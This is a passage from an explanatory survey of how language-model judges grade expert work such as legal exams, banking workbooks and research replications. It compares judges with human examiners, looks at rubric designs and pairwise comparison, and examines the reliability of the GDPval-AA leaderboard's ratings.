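3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract the judge's share from the reviewer's. The judge wins against this reviewer if a statistical test shows that the difference is below an allowance, here 0.15. The allowance is there because a judge is cheaper than a person and may be slightly worse.
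5. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of reviewers the judge wins against, and a rate of 0.5 or more is a pass.

If three reviewers give an answer 50, 60 and 74 points and the judge gives it 63, the judge is closer to the first two reviewers than the third reviewer is. The judge differs from them by 13 and 3 points, while the third reviewer differs by 24 and 14.

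On the human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers, so it passed with a winning rate of 0.60. One of those three had marked 15 answers. The judge was at least as close as this reviewer to the other reviewers' marks on 11 of them, and the reviewer was at least as close as the judge on 5. The judge did not win against another reviewer, where it was closer on 10 of 21 answers and the reviewer was closer on 11. That difference is well within the allowance, but 21 answers were too few to establish that the judge's true shortfall is.

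On the model-written answers, the judge beat none of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.00. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of these answers. Claude Opus 4.7, one of five other judges in the study, was closer than one reviewer on seven of nine answers and still did not win. But the small samples may not fully explain the result, since GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as the reviewer on 62% of human-written answers and only 41% of model-written ones, averaged over the five reviewers.

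The pass is uncertain too. With five reviewers, the winning rate moves in steps of 0.20, so a judge that scored 0.60 would have failed if it had lost to one more reviewer. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers per reviewer, but BenGER had at most 21. When Nagl and colleagues resampled the answers to estimate the uncertainty, no judge's 95% interval was entirely above 0.5. They call the pass a promising direction rather than an established result.

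The model-written answers matter more for a benchmark because its judge will grade answers like these. None of the six judges passed the check on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more generous than the reviewers by 6.8 points on human-written answers and by 18.2 points on model-written ones. A check that used only students' work would have missed most of its leniency on model-written answers.

### A missing citation in the Thai bar exam

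Gaps like BenGER's can arise from random error or because some experts mark more strictly than others. Experts may also disagree because they read the grading rules differently, and in that case averaging their marks combines two different answers to a legal question.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement among experts grading a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers, from five candidates who each answered three questions. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, the model solution and the candidate's answer, and gave a mark out of 10.

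The main panel of judges was Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few answers, with 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.91 for the models and −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners.

Three answers to one question account for nearly all the difference. Without them, alpha is 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. In each answer, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but did not cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that decides the point. The regulation allows 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but it has no rule for answers that fail to cite a decisive section.

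The table shows the marks for these answers, with GPT-5.4 Nano added because it came closest to examiner A.

| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
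| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Examiner A treated the omission as decisive, while B and C gave credit for the substance of the argument. The three main judges mentioned the missing section in all nine of their explanations but judged it less severely than A did.

Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, a score that Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as in or near the majority reading. Three others fell between the two readings. The remaining model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave marks like A's on two answers but not on the other, so no model reproduced the minority reading throughout.

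The models may have given marks similar to B and C's for different reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, gave these answers 7.5 or 8, but its explanations show that it was mainly rewarding the correct conclusion. The disputed marks are also all about the same omission in one question, so the study cannot show how often models would agree with the majority in other disputes.

### Why choosing by agreement favours the majority

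Benchmark makers often try several judges and keep the one that agrees best with the experts. On the disputed Thai answers, this method would exclude any judge that read the regulation as examiner A did. The examiners' average marks for the three answers were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A judge that copied A would be 3.7 points from those averages, while one that copied B would be 1.6 points away. If the reference were the majority's verdict instead of the average, the judge that copied A would count as wrong.

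A judge that gave all three answers a 5 would come closest to the average, less than 0.2 points away, even though no examiner gave any of these answers a 5. The average combines scores from two readings of the rule, so a judge chosen to match it may not follow either reading.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that selecting a judge by agreement builds the majority reading into it. Such selection cannot explain why most models in their study leaned towards the majority, because they chose their three main judges to come from different companies, before seeing any marks, and reported all 26 models. Choosing among these models by agreement would remove the few that did not lean that way.

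More capable models would not necessarily help. Eight of the 26 models had also taken the exam, and the examiners who graded them did not know that any candidate was a model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but as judges they gave the disputed answers similar average scores, 6.0 and 6.5.

### What exam boards do about disagreement

Exam boards must ensure that a candidate's mark doesn't depend on who grades the answers. Nagl describes several methods that high-stakes exams use to do this, and the new US bar exam, NextGen, applies most of them to its written answers.

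Before marking begins, examiners practise on the same scripts so that they apply the same standard. During marking, some boards include scripts with known marks to catch examiners who have become stricter or more lenient. A benchmark maker could check a model judge in the same way, particularly after its developer updates it. Training the examiners would probably have reduced the disagreement in the Thai study, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues left it out because they wanted to observe how examiners differ without it. Their alpha of 0.36 therefore measures agreement among examiners who had not first compared their standards.

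In double marking, two examiners grade the same script independently. By the formula above, this would raise the reliability of BenGER's marks from 0.63 for one reviewer to 0.77. The examiners must not see each other's marks, because an examiner who has seen the first mark tends to give a similar one. Experts who check a judge should likewise decide on their own mark before they see the judge's.

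Double marking shows where examiners disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Averaging A's and B's marks for the first Thai answer would give 4, which fits neither examiner's reading. Boards therefore have another examiner adjudicate when two marks are too far apart. On the Thai question, an adjudicator could rule on how many marks to deduct for a missing section, and the examiners could then apply that ruling to every script.

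A benchmark maker could write the adjudicator's ruling into the rubric and test whether the judge follows it. Adjudication also discards one of the readings, but someone with authority makes the choice openly and gives reasons. If the benchmark maker instead selects a judge by its agreement with the experts' average, the choice between readings may go unnoticed.

### Is a judge within the experts' range good enough?

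There is a reasonable case for grading to a single expert's standard, even when experts disagree. A client usually relies on one lawyer's opinion, not the average opinion of the profession. According to Nagl, German examination law requires each examiner to apply the same standard to every script but allows different examiners to have different standards. Language-model judges are well suited to applying one standard consistently. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same model-written answers repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points.

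The choice of judge also made little difference to BenGER's ranking of 12 models. The rankings from the five other judges correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. If a benchmark is meant to show which models are better, disagreement over individual answers may do little harm.

The argument against accepting any grade within the experts' range is that experts differ most on the work that is hardest to assess, so the standard is most lenient where a judge most needs checking. For example, the judge in LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed the alternative-annotator test against three experts whose agreement with one another was only 0.49 (weighted kappa).

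Good agreement on most of the work can also hide a consistent error on the rest. If the three Thai examiners divided a large pile of scripts at random, about a third of the candidates who omitted section 1023/1 would get a very low mark. A single judge would give all of them the milder mark, so a model that regularly left out this decisive section would lose much less than it would with the examiners.

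Reference solutions can also lead a grader to mark defensible alternatives wrong. German law forbids examiners from marking a consistently argued, defensible solution wrong merely because it differs from the model solution. In BenGER, the judge and reviewers disagreed mostly about presentation and about results that an answer reached by a different route from the reference solution's. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested an automatic grader of legal answers with defensible alternatives.

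A model judge may also miss errors that experts consider fatal. Michał Karp and colleagues (2025) had models write three judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's public-procurement appeals board. A model judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90 out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the gap between the model judge and the committee is far larger than the average gap between reviewers in BenGER.

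How much these errors matter depends on what the score is for. BenGER's six judges largely agreed on the ranking, but the share of model-written answers they passed ranged from 58% when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge to 88% when Qwen3.5-397B was. A buyer could use any of the six rankings to choose the best available model, but would get very different answers about whether its work is good enough. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using judges for benchmarks and student feedback, but only as assistants to the examiner when the mark counts towards a qualification.

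Benchmark makers could accept more than one mark when experts disagree. For the first Thai answer, they could accept either 0 to 1 or 7 to 8 until an adjudicator had ruled, and count a 4 as wrong. Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) found that judges chosen using a single forced label performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with a method that allows several acceptable labels. Experts must still decide which disagreements are legitimate and which are mistakes, and the disagreements can't be found if only one expert grades each deliverable.

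## Experiments on rubric design and direct comparison

Most of the studies so far compare a judge's marks with experts' and do not vary the grading method. Other researchers keep the deliverables fixed and change the method, for example by splitting up the rubric, showing the judge less of it at a time, or asking it to compare deliverables instead of marking them. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the grading or from chance.

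### What is lost when a vague criterion becomes checkable

Suppose a model has to value a company in a spreadsheet, and the rubric includes the criterion "the valuation is sound". Two bankers could disagree about it without being able to point to the cell that decides the matter. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of thinking, requires each criterion to be clear and measurable, to test one thing, and not to depend on the others. By those rules, the vague criterion might become four:

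1. The workbook discounts five years of forecast cash flow at 9%, the rate in the client's brief.
2. The assumed growth rate after the fifth year is between 1% and 3%.
3. The workbook subtracts net debt from the value of the business to get the value of the shares.
4. The value per share in the summary matches the one in the workbook.

A judge can check each of these criteria by looking at a few cells, but a workbook that meets all four may still be unsound. None of them covers whether the cash flow forecast is believable, so a valuation in which a declining newspaper publisher triples its cash flow would pass.

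The second criterion also allows very different results. The value of all cash flows after the fifth year is proportional to (1 + g) / (r − g), where r is the discount rate and g the growth rate. At a discount rate of 9%, this factor is 12.6 for 1% growth and 17.2 for 3%, so one passing workbook can value those cash flows 36% higher than another. A banker judging the valuation as a whole would ask which growth rate suits this company. The first two criteria would also fail a well-argued valuation that used the share prices of similar companies instead of discounted cash flow.

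Splitting a criterion can accidentally change its weight. If the vague criterion was one of ten with equal weight, it counted for 10% of the mark, but the four new ones would make up 4 of 13, or 31%. The rubric's author can avoid this by giving each new criterion a quarter of the original weight, or by grouping the four under a heading with a fixed weight.

### PaperBench's tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses such groups on a large scale. AI agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days per paper. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric. The top level is the whole replication, the next might hold the paper's main contributions, and further levels break these into smaller requirements. The judge marks only the criteria at the ends of the branches, pass or fail. The score for each item above them is the weighted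 average of the items directly below it. If a contribution carries 40% of the total weight and has four equally weighted criteria, each criterion is worth 10% of the total.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these pass/fail criteria, or about 416 per paper. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. They wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors, which took several weeks.

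Each criterion checks whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to establish a replication, but the other two types of criteria give partial credit to agents that partly succeed. The mix of types has a large effect on the score. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full rubrics and 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that marks only the code.

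To test language models as judges, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 for $66 per submission, or about 16 cents per criterion. The larger o1 reached 0.84 for $830, GPT-4o reached 0.73 for $120, and random guessing scored 0.49. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so the saving is large, though the team says its judge is less accurate than an expert. The models date from early 2025, and five papers are a small sample of the kinds of work a judge might have to grade.

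### One rubric for many documents

A rubric that takes weeks to write is hard to justify for a single task. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses one rubric for each of 11 types of task, such as summarising a court case or writing a clinical note, and applies each rubric to 50 or 100 samples. The rubric lists what any document of that type should contain. For a case summary, this includes the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. A reference document written by a person supplies the correct content for each sample.

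Their grading method, CLEAR, has three steps:

1. A language model goes through the deliverable and extracts the information on each rubric item, or notes that there is none.
2. A language model does the same for the reference document in most of the tasks.
3. A judge compares the two extracts for each item and decides whether each contains the information in the other.

Precision is the share of items on which the deliverable adds nothing to the reference, and recall is the share on which it covers everything in the reference. If the reference gives the remedy sought as an injunction and damages, but the model's summary mentions only damages, the item counts towards precision but not recall. The final F1 score combines the two measures.

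Ruan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the steps in CLEAR. People and models checked the reference extracts for court cases and clinical notes and found them over 90% faithful and complete. Extracts from Qwen2.5-72B, the cheaper model that processes the deliverables, matched GPT-4o's with an average F1 of 90.1% on four types of task. For the comparison step, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed at a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89. None of these figures measures how closely CLEAR's final scores match the marks experts would give.

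CLEAR separates missing content from incorrect content, which a simple checklist might confuse. The models produced some content for more than 67% of the required items, but the best average F1 score was only 26.8%, because much of that content was wrong. Many of these items could have passed a criterion such as "the summary covers the remedy sought". However, CLEAR treats the reference as complete, so a correct and useful fact missing from the reference lowers the deliverable's precision.

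### Scaled marks and penalties

A criterion can also have a scale, such as 1 to 5, and a rubric can subtract points for faults. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that supports both. When a rubric includes positive criteria, the software adds the weights of those the work meets, subtracts the penalties, and divides by the total positive weight. It then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

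They tested pass/fail and scaled criteria on 100 chatbot conversations that a language model had written to be good or bad in known ways. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct verdict on factual accuracy, the only pass/fail criterion, in 87% of cases. On four scaled criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it gave exactly the right mark in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one step of it in 85% to 93%.

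This doesn't establish that pass/fail marking is more accurate, because a scale has more possible wrong answers and naturalness may be harder to judge than factual accuracy in any format. A fair test would have the judge mark the same quality in both formats. A near miss, like an isolated error on a pass/fail criterion, affects a pass rate more than an average.

### How many criteria at once

Marking each criterion in a separate session keeps one verdict from influencing another, but it can be expensive because the judge has to reread the work each time. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, stopped one such run because a single investment-banking task had cost $189.

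The researchers used 24 tasks from a benchmark of junior bankers' work, where a task takes a banker five hours on average. AI agents had produced the workbooks, presentations and other files, and the rubrics had a median of 104 criteria. Two practising bankers marked each criterion, agreeing on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer decided the final marks. The researchers then varied how many criteria their own judging program, Gandalf, marked in one session. The table's F1 score is for unmet criteria, so a judge scores higher for finding faults and lower for raising false alarms. The cost covers all 24 tasks.

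| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Reducing the batch size from 64 criteria to 16 raised the score slightly, and even smaller batches cost much more without improving it further. The choice of model made a bigger difference. With about half a rubric per session, F1 ranged from 0.719 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.895 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

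*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found little effect from batching. On 3,434 verdicts pooled from several data sets, one judge's accuracy changed by −0.5 percentage points when it marked the whole rubric at once (95% interval −1.9 to +0.8). On the coding records in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, however, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria. Gandalf can reopen a file or run a calculation for each criterion, which may be why it handles large batches better.

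Dücker and colleagues also compared judges with different access to the work, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. Gandalf, which opens the original files, was wrong on 9.2% of the banking criteria. A program that gives the judge text extracted from the files was wrong on 10.3%, and Autorubric, which saw only the record of the agent's actions, was wrong on 11.1%. A fourth program, which could open files but followed fixed steps, was wrong on 18.5%. Access to the files therefore does not guarantee accuracy, and a judge can sometimes do nearly as well without it. Many of the criteria stated the expected figure, which the judge could find in the text or the record.

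Access mattered more on 24 personal-assistant tasks, where a criterion might be whether the agent had sent a message. Gandalf's error rate was 5.3%, compared with 21.8% for the program that used extracted text. Gandalf's developers ran both comparisons but have not released the personal-assistant data, so outsiders can repeat only the banking test. In that test, the three better programs still had error rates of 14% to 17% on criteria about how the work looks and on criteria about whether a value agrees between sheets or files.

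### RAND's case for the simple method

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, compared five ways of giving a marking scheme to a judge:

- Single rubric: the judge receives the whole scheme and the work in one call and gives one mark.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the scheme with more detailed rules, examples and a role for the judge to play.
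- List of items: the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: a language model breaks the scheme into a tree of criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using synthetic examples.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that produce the smallest error on synthetic examples.

Dev and colleagues tried these methods on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, long answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The judges were five older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows the average distance from the experts' marks, as a percentage of the marking scale and averaged over the five judges. They did not try every method on every set.

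| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the smallest average error on three of the four sets. On the biology answers, checking items separately did better on average, mostly because it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still did better with the single rubric on that set. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying separate checks with smaller models or when there are many items.

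The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single-rubric judges with weaker models that also used the single rubric, so it measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence for the simple method is in the table, but the report doesn't test whether the differences between methods are statistically significant.

Some of the complicated methods may also have failed for reasons largely unrelated to their complexity. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the synthetic examples too closely. On the DNA orders, four of the five judges had the same error, 18.8%, with the optimised prompts, which suggests that those prompts led them to give the same marks regardless of the work.

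The results for criteria decomposition are weak evidence about checklists that experts write. A language model had split up a scheme that the essay graders used to give one overall mark, so a judge that also gives one overall mark has an obvious advantage in matching them. The biology experts worked from lists of up to 22 items, and the list method was competitive on their answers. A judge may do best when it marks in the same way as the experts.

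*Time to REFLECT* (2026) qualifies RAND's advice. It tested whether judges could detect faults in the work of research agents, and found them consistently more accurate when they examined one step or one part of an answer at a time. Rubrics for final answers also helped every judge tested, by as much as 33.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the study divided up the work rather than the marking scheme, and it tested finding particular faults, which is a different task from giving an overall mark. A benchmark maker who needs to catch a wrong figure on page 30 should give more weight to this result than to RAND's essays.

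### Worked examples and panels of judges

A benchmark maker can put marked examples in the judge's instructions, like the practice scripts that exam boards use. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on students' chemistry answers, which averaged about 120 words. Five marked examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% across 819 verdicts. They corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Such examples would take a lot of computation for long deliverables, because the judge would have to read several marked workbooks before the one it was grading.

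On the chatbot conversations, removing examples lowered the judge's accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for the much weaker LLaMA 3.1 8B.

Panels of judges were no more dependable. Running three or five copies of the same judge and combining their verdicts raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of all three models reached 57.1%, below the 60.4% Gemini reached alone, because the weakest member was right only 19.4% of the time. Each setting ran only once, on 80 conversations, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. A panel of equally good judges might do better, but the benchmark maker would first have to test each judge.

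### Lawyers compare and score the same kind of work

All of these variations still mark each deliverable separately. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested whether experts judge better when they compare two deliverables directly. The test needs deliverables whose order of quality is already known, and using either method to set that order would bias the test towards that method.

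The researchers constructed work at three quality levels for 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase and preparing counter-arguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. The team produced 50 versions at each level so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

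Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded the work. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task.

They preferred the higher-level work in 66.9% of comparisons. With the rubric, the higher-level work scored better 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes.

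The gap widens when many lawyers' verdicts are combined. If 17 lawyers each independently have a 66.9% chance of choosing correctly, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. In the study, the pooled comparisons ranked the excellent work above the intermediate work on 97% of the tasks, while the average rubric scores did so on 57%.

The time saved by comparing depends on the number of deliverables. Three deliverables require either three scores or three comparisons, so comparing is much faster. Scoring ten deliverables would take about 47 minutes at the median time, but comparing every pair would require 45 comparisons and take about 86 minutes. Leaderboards with many models avoid this by comparing only some of the pairs.

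Eight language models graded the same kind of work, and all eight ranked it more accurately by comparing pieces directly than by scoring them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 preferred the higher-level work in 59.9% of comparisons but gave it the better rubric score only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.0% and 46.5%.

Penalties explain much of GPT-5.4's failure with the rubrics. On average, it gave intermediate, good and excellent work 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the right order, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults. The totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 put the excellent work last. Without the deductions, its average scores ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. For the lawyers, removing deductions made little difference. They had trouble because two levels of work tied about three quarters of the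 time when compared on a single criterion, so most criteria did little to separate better work from worse.

### How much of the advantage is length

The higher-level document was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A judge that always picked the longer document would therefore have scored higher than every lawyer and model in the study. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 89.0% could reflect legal judgement, a preference for longer documents, or both.

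To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return for 300 more comparisons. Each comparison paired an excellent document the lawyer had judged before with a new, longer document of a lower level. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changes, then

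70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L,

where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With only 12 lawyers, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 43% to 94%.

This may not be a bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses and that a client would want to know about. But the new documents came from the same lower-level instructions, with a request for more words, and the lawyers still preferred them slightly more than half the time. The comparisons therefore probably don't measure legal quality alone.

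Another limitation is that the drafts in the constructed order improved on all six qualities at once, while real drafts are usually better in some ways and worse in others. The study tested mixed drafts only with GPT-5.4, which again did better by comparing, at 58% against 45%. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience recovered the constructed order least well by comparing, at 55.7%. There were few of them, but they may have valued qualities other than those the instructions varied.

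The experiment also used BigLaw Bench's fixed rubrics, which were written to score the tasks and not designed to separate these three levels. Some had only two or three criteria. More demanding criteria might have produced fewer ties. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on these rubrics to rank similar documents, but weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

### A ranking without a pass mark

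Even a perfect comparison only ranks the outputs, so if two closing checklists both omit a required consent, one of them still wins. A rubric can include that consent as a criterion, and anyone who disputes the score can see which criterion lowered it.

But rubric scores also depend on the judge, as the varying pass rates from BenGER's judges showed. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same when two language models applied 931 criteria to research reports by three AI systems. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but OpenAI's system met 62.0% of the weighted criteria according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1% according to Gemini 3 Flash.

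Comparisons can get closer to an absolute standard if one of the two deliverables is of known quality. GDPval's graders compare each model's work with a professional's, so a model that wins half the time is about as good as those professionals by the graders' standards.

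## What live leaderboards show about their judges

Artificial Analysis runs two leaderboards, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, that depend on language-model judges. The leaderboards' records show what happens to judges in regular use, as developers retire old models and Artificial Analysis revises the scale. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because a new leaderboard version usually changes several things at once.

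### From one judge to three

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks from OpenAI's GDPval but replaces the expert graders with language-model judges. Each model attempts every task once, as an agent that can browse the web and run code. A judge then receives the task, its reference files and two models' deliverables, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The judge receives documents as images as well as text, so it can detect a broken layout.

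In January 2026, GDPval-AA joined the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge until Google retired it and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, says the company reported testing its first judge for self-preference but gives no result. The best Google model was ninth on that leaderboard in July, so the judge didn't put Google's models first, though it could still have raised them by a few places.

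Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2 on 16 June. The new version introduced a rotating panel of three judges, raised the limit on agent turns from 100 to 250 per task, and set human performance at 1,000 on the rating scale.

The Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected win rate, so results from before and after the change can be compared. With the single judge, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, a gap of 121 points, which gives Opus an expected win rate of 67%. Version 2, which used the panel, rated them at 1638 and 1531, a gap of 107 points, or 65%. The panel therefore gave nearly the same result for this pair as the single judge, although both ratings fell by about 250 points because the scale had moved. The agents also had more turns and better software in version 2, so better work by one model could have hidden a larger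 effect of the new judges.

Ratings can also move between versions. Claude Fable 5 had 1818 points when version 2 came out and about 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru. Each new model adds comparisons that can shift the ratings of models already listed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it samples comparisons and reset the scale to make ratings more stable as models join. Later that month it updated the panel to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Version 2.1 then fixed the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

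### A panel that does not vote

Only one member of the panel judges each comparison. The judges' individual preferences therefore average out over many comparisons, but no other judge corrects a mistake in any one of them.

Suppose a judge prefers work from its own model family 60% of the time when the two deliverables are equally good. If it were the only judge, its family would lead by 70 points. On a panel with two fair judges, its family's average win rate would be 53.3%, a lead of 23 points.

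If all three judges have this habit, it would cancel out in matches between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which each have a judge on the panel. Models from other companies would be 23 points worse off against all three. Any such handicap has not kept other companies from ranking near the top, since Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro are second and third. OpenAI has no model in the top fifteen, despite having a judge on the panel. But these rankings can't be used to measure bias, because nobody knows how fair judges would have ranked the models.

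Gemini 3.8 Flash judges all tasks with audio or video files, which it can process directly. No other judge's preferences offset its own on those tasks.

### Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, criticised version 2 the day it was announced. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that AI models were judging other AI models, that the questions were public, and that it was unclear how the company had established the human rating. Blockchain.News also reported that he had made the first two objections in April, when Gemini 3.1 was the only judge. He wrote then that the benchmark "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news.

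The judges do rank models that differ greatly in ability in the same order as experts, so that earlier verdict goes too far. On GDPval-AA's old scale, systems-analysis.ru lists GPT-5 at 1294 and GPT-4o at 348, a gap of 946 points. OpenAI's experts also preferred GPT-5's work, but by the Elo formula, the two models' win rates against human professionals imply a gap of only about 260 points. The judges may not be the main reason for the difference, because GPT-4o may have used the agent's tools poorly.

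The objection about the human rating is stronger. In its announcement, the company does not explain whose work represented human performance, how many comparisons included that work, or who judged them. If the panel of language models did, the human rating of 1,000 reflects their judgments, and experts might have rated the work differently.

The human rating also implies that Claude Opus 4.8, with 1638 points, should beat human work 97.5% of the time. In OpenAI's first round of expert grading, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. Models have improved since 2025, so the prediction may be right, but experts would need to grade some of the same pairs to confirm it. The prediction may also be an extrapolation, because GDPval-AA mostly matches models with similar ratings, and the strongest models may rarely have been compared directly with the human work. Their lead over it would then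 be the sum of many smaller leads over weaker models.

Version 2.1 no longer uses human work to set the scale, so this objection no longer applies, though the change doesn't resolve it. The top model's rating of 1866 now means it should beat one particular DeepSeek model 82% of the time.

GDPval's tasks are public, so developers can practise on them, and a judge that sees only the finished work cannot tell whether they have. The September announcement doesn't mention Mollick, but it gives preventing gaming as a reason for doubling the share of private test sets in the index to 40%. At the same time, the company cut GDPval-AA's weight from 20% to 10%. It removed the benchmark from the index in October but still publishes it separately.

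### What a ten-point lead means

Artificial Analysis currently puts Claude Opus 5.5 first on GDPval-AA with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The ten-point gap between first and third gives Opus an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 51.4%.

If the two models met once on each of the 220 tasks, Opus would be expected to win about 113 and Kimi 107.

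The published 95% intervals are ±26 points for Opus and ±27 for Kimi. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between them is ±37 points (the square root of 26² + 27², rounded). The true gap could then be anywhere from 27 points in Kimi's favour to 47 in Opus's, which corresponds to an expected score for Opus of between 46% and 57%. By the same calculation, Opus isn't clearly ahead of any of the next five entries.

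Such an interval reflects the limited number of comparisons. After n comparisons with evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, the standard error of a model's rating is about 347/√n points, so an interval of ±26 corresponds to about 690 comparisons, or roughly three per task.

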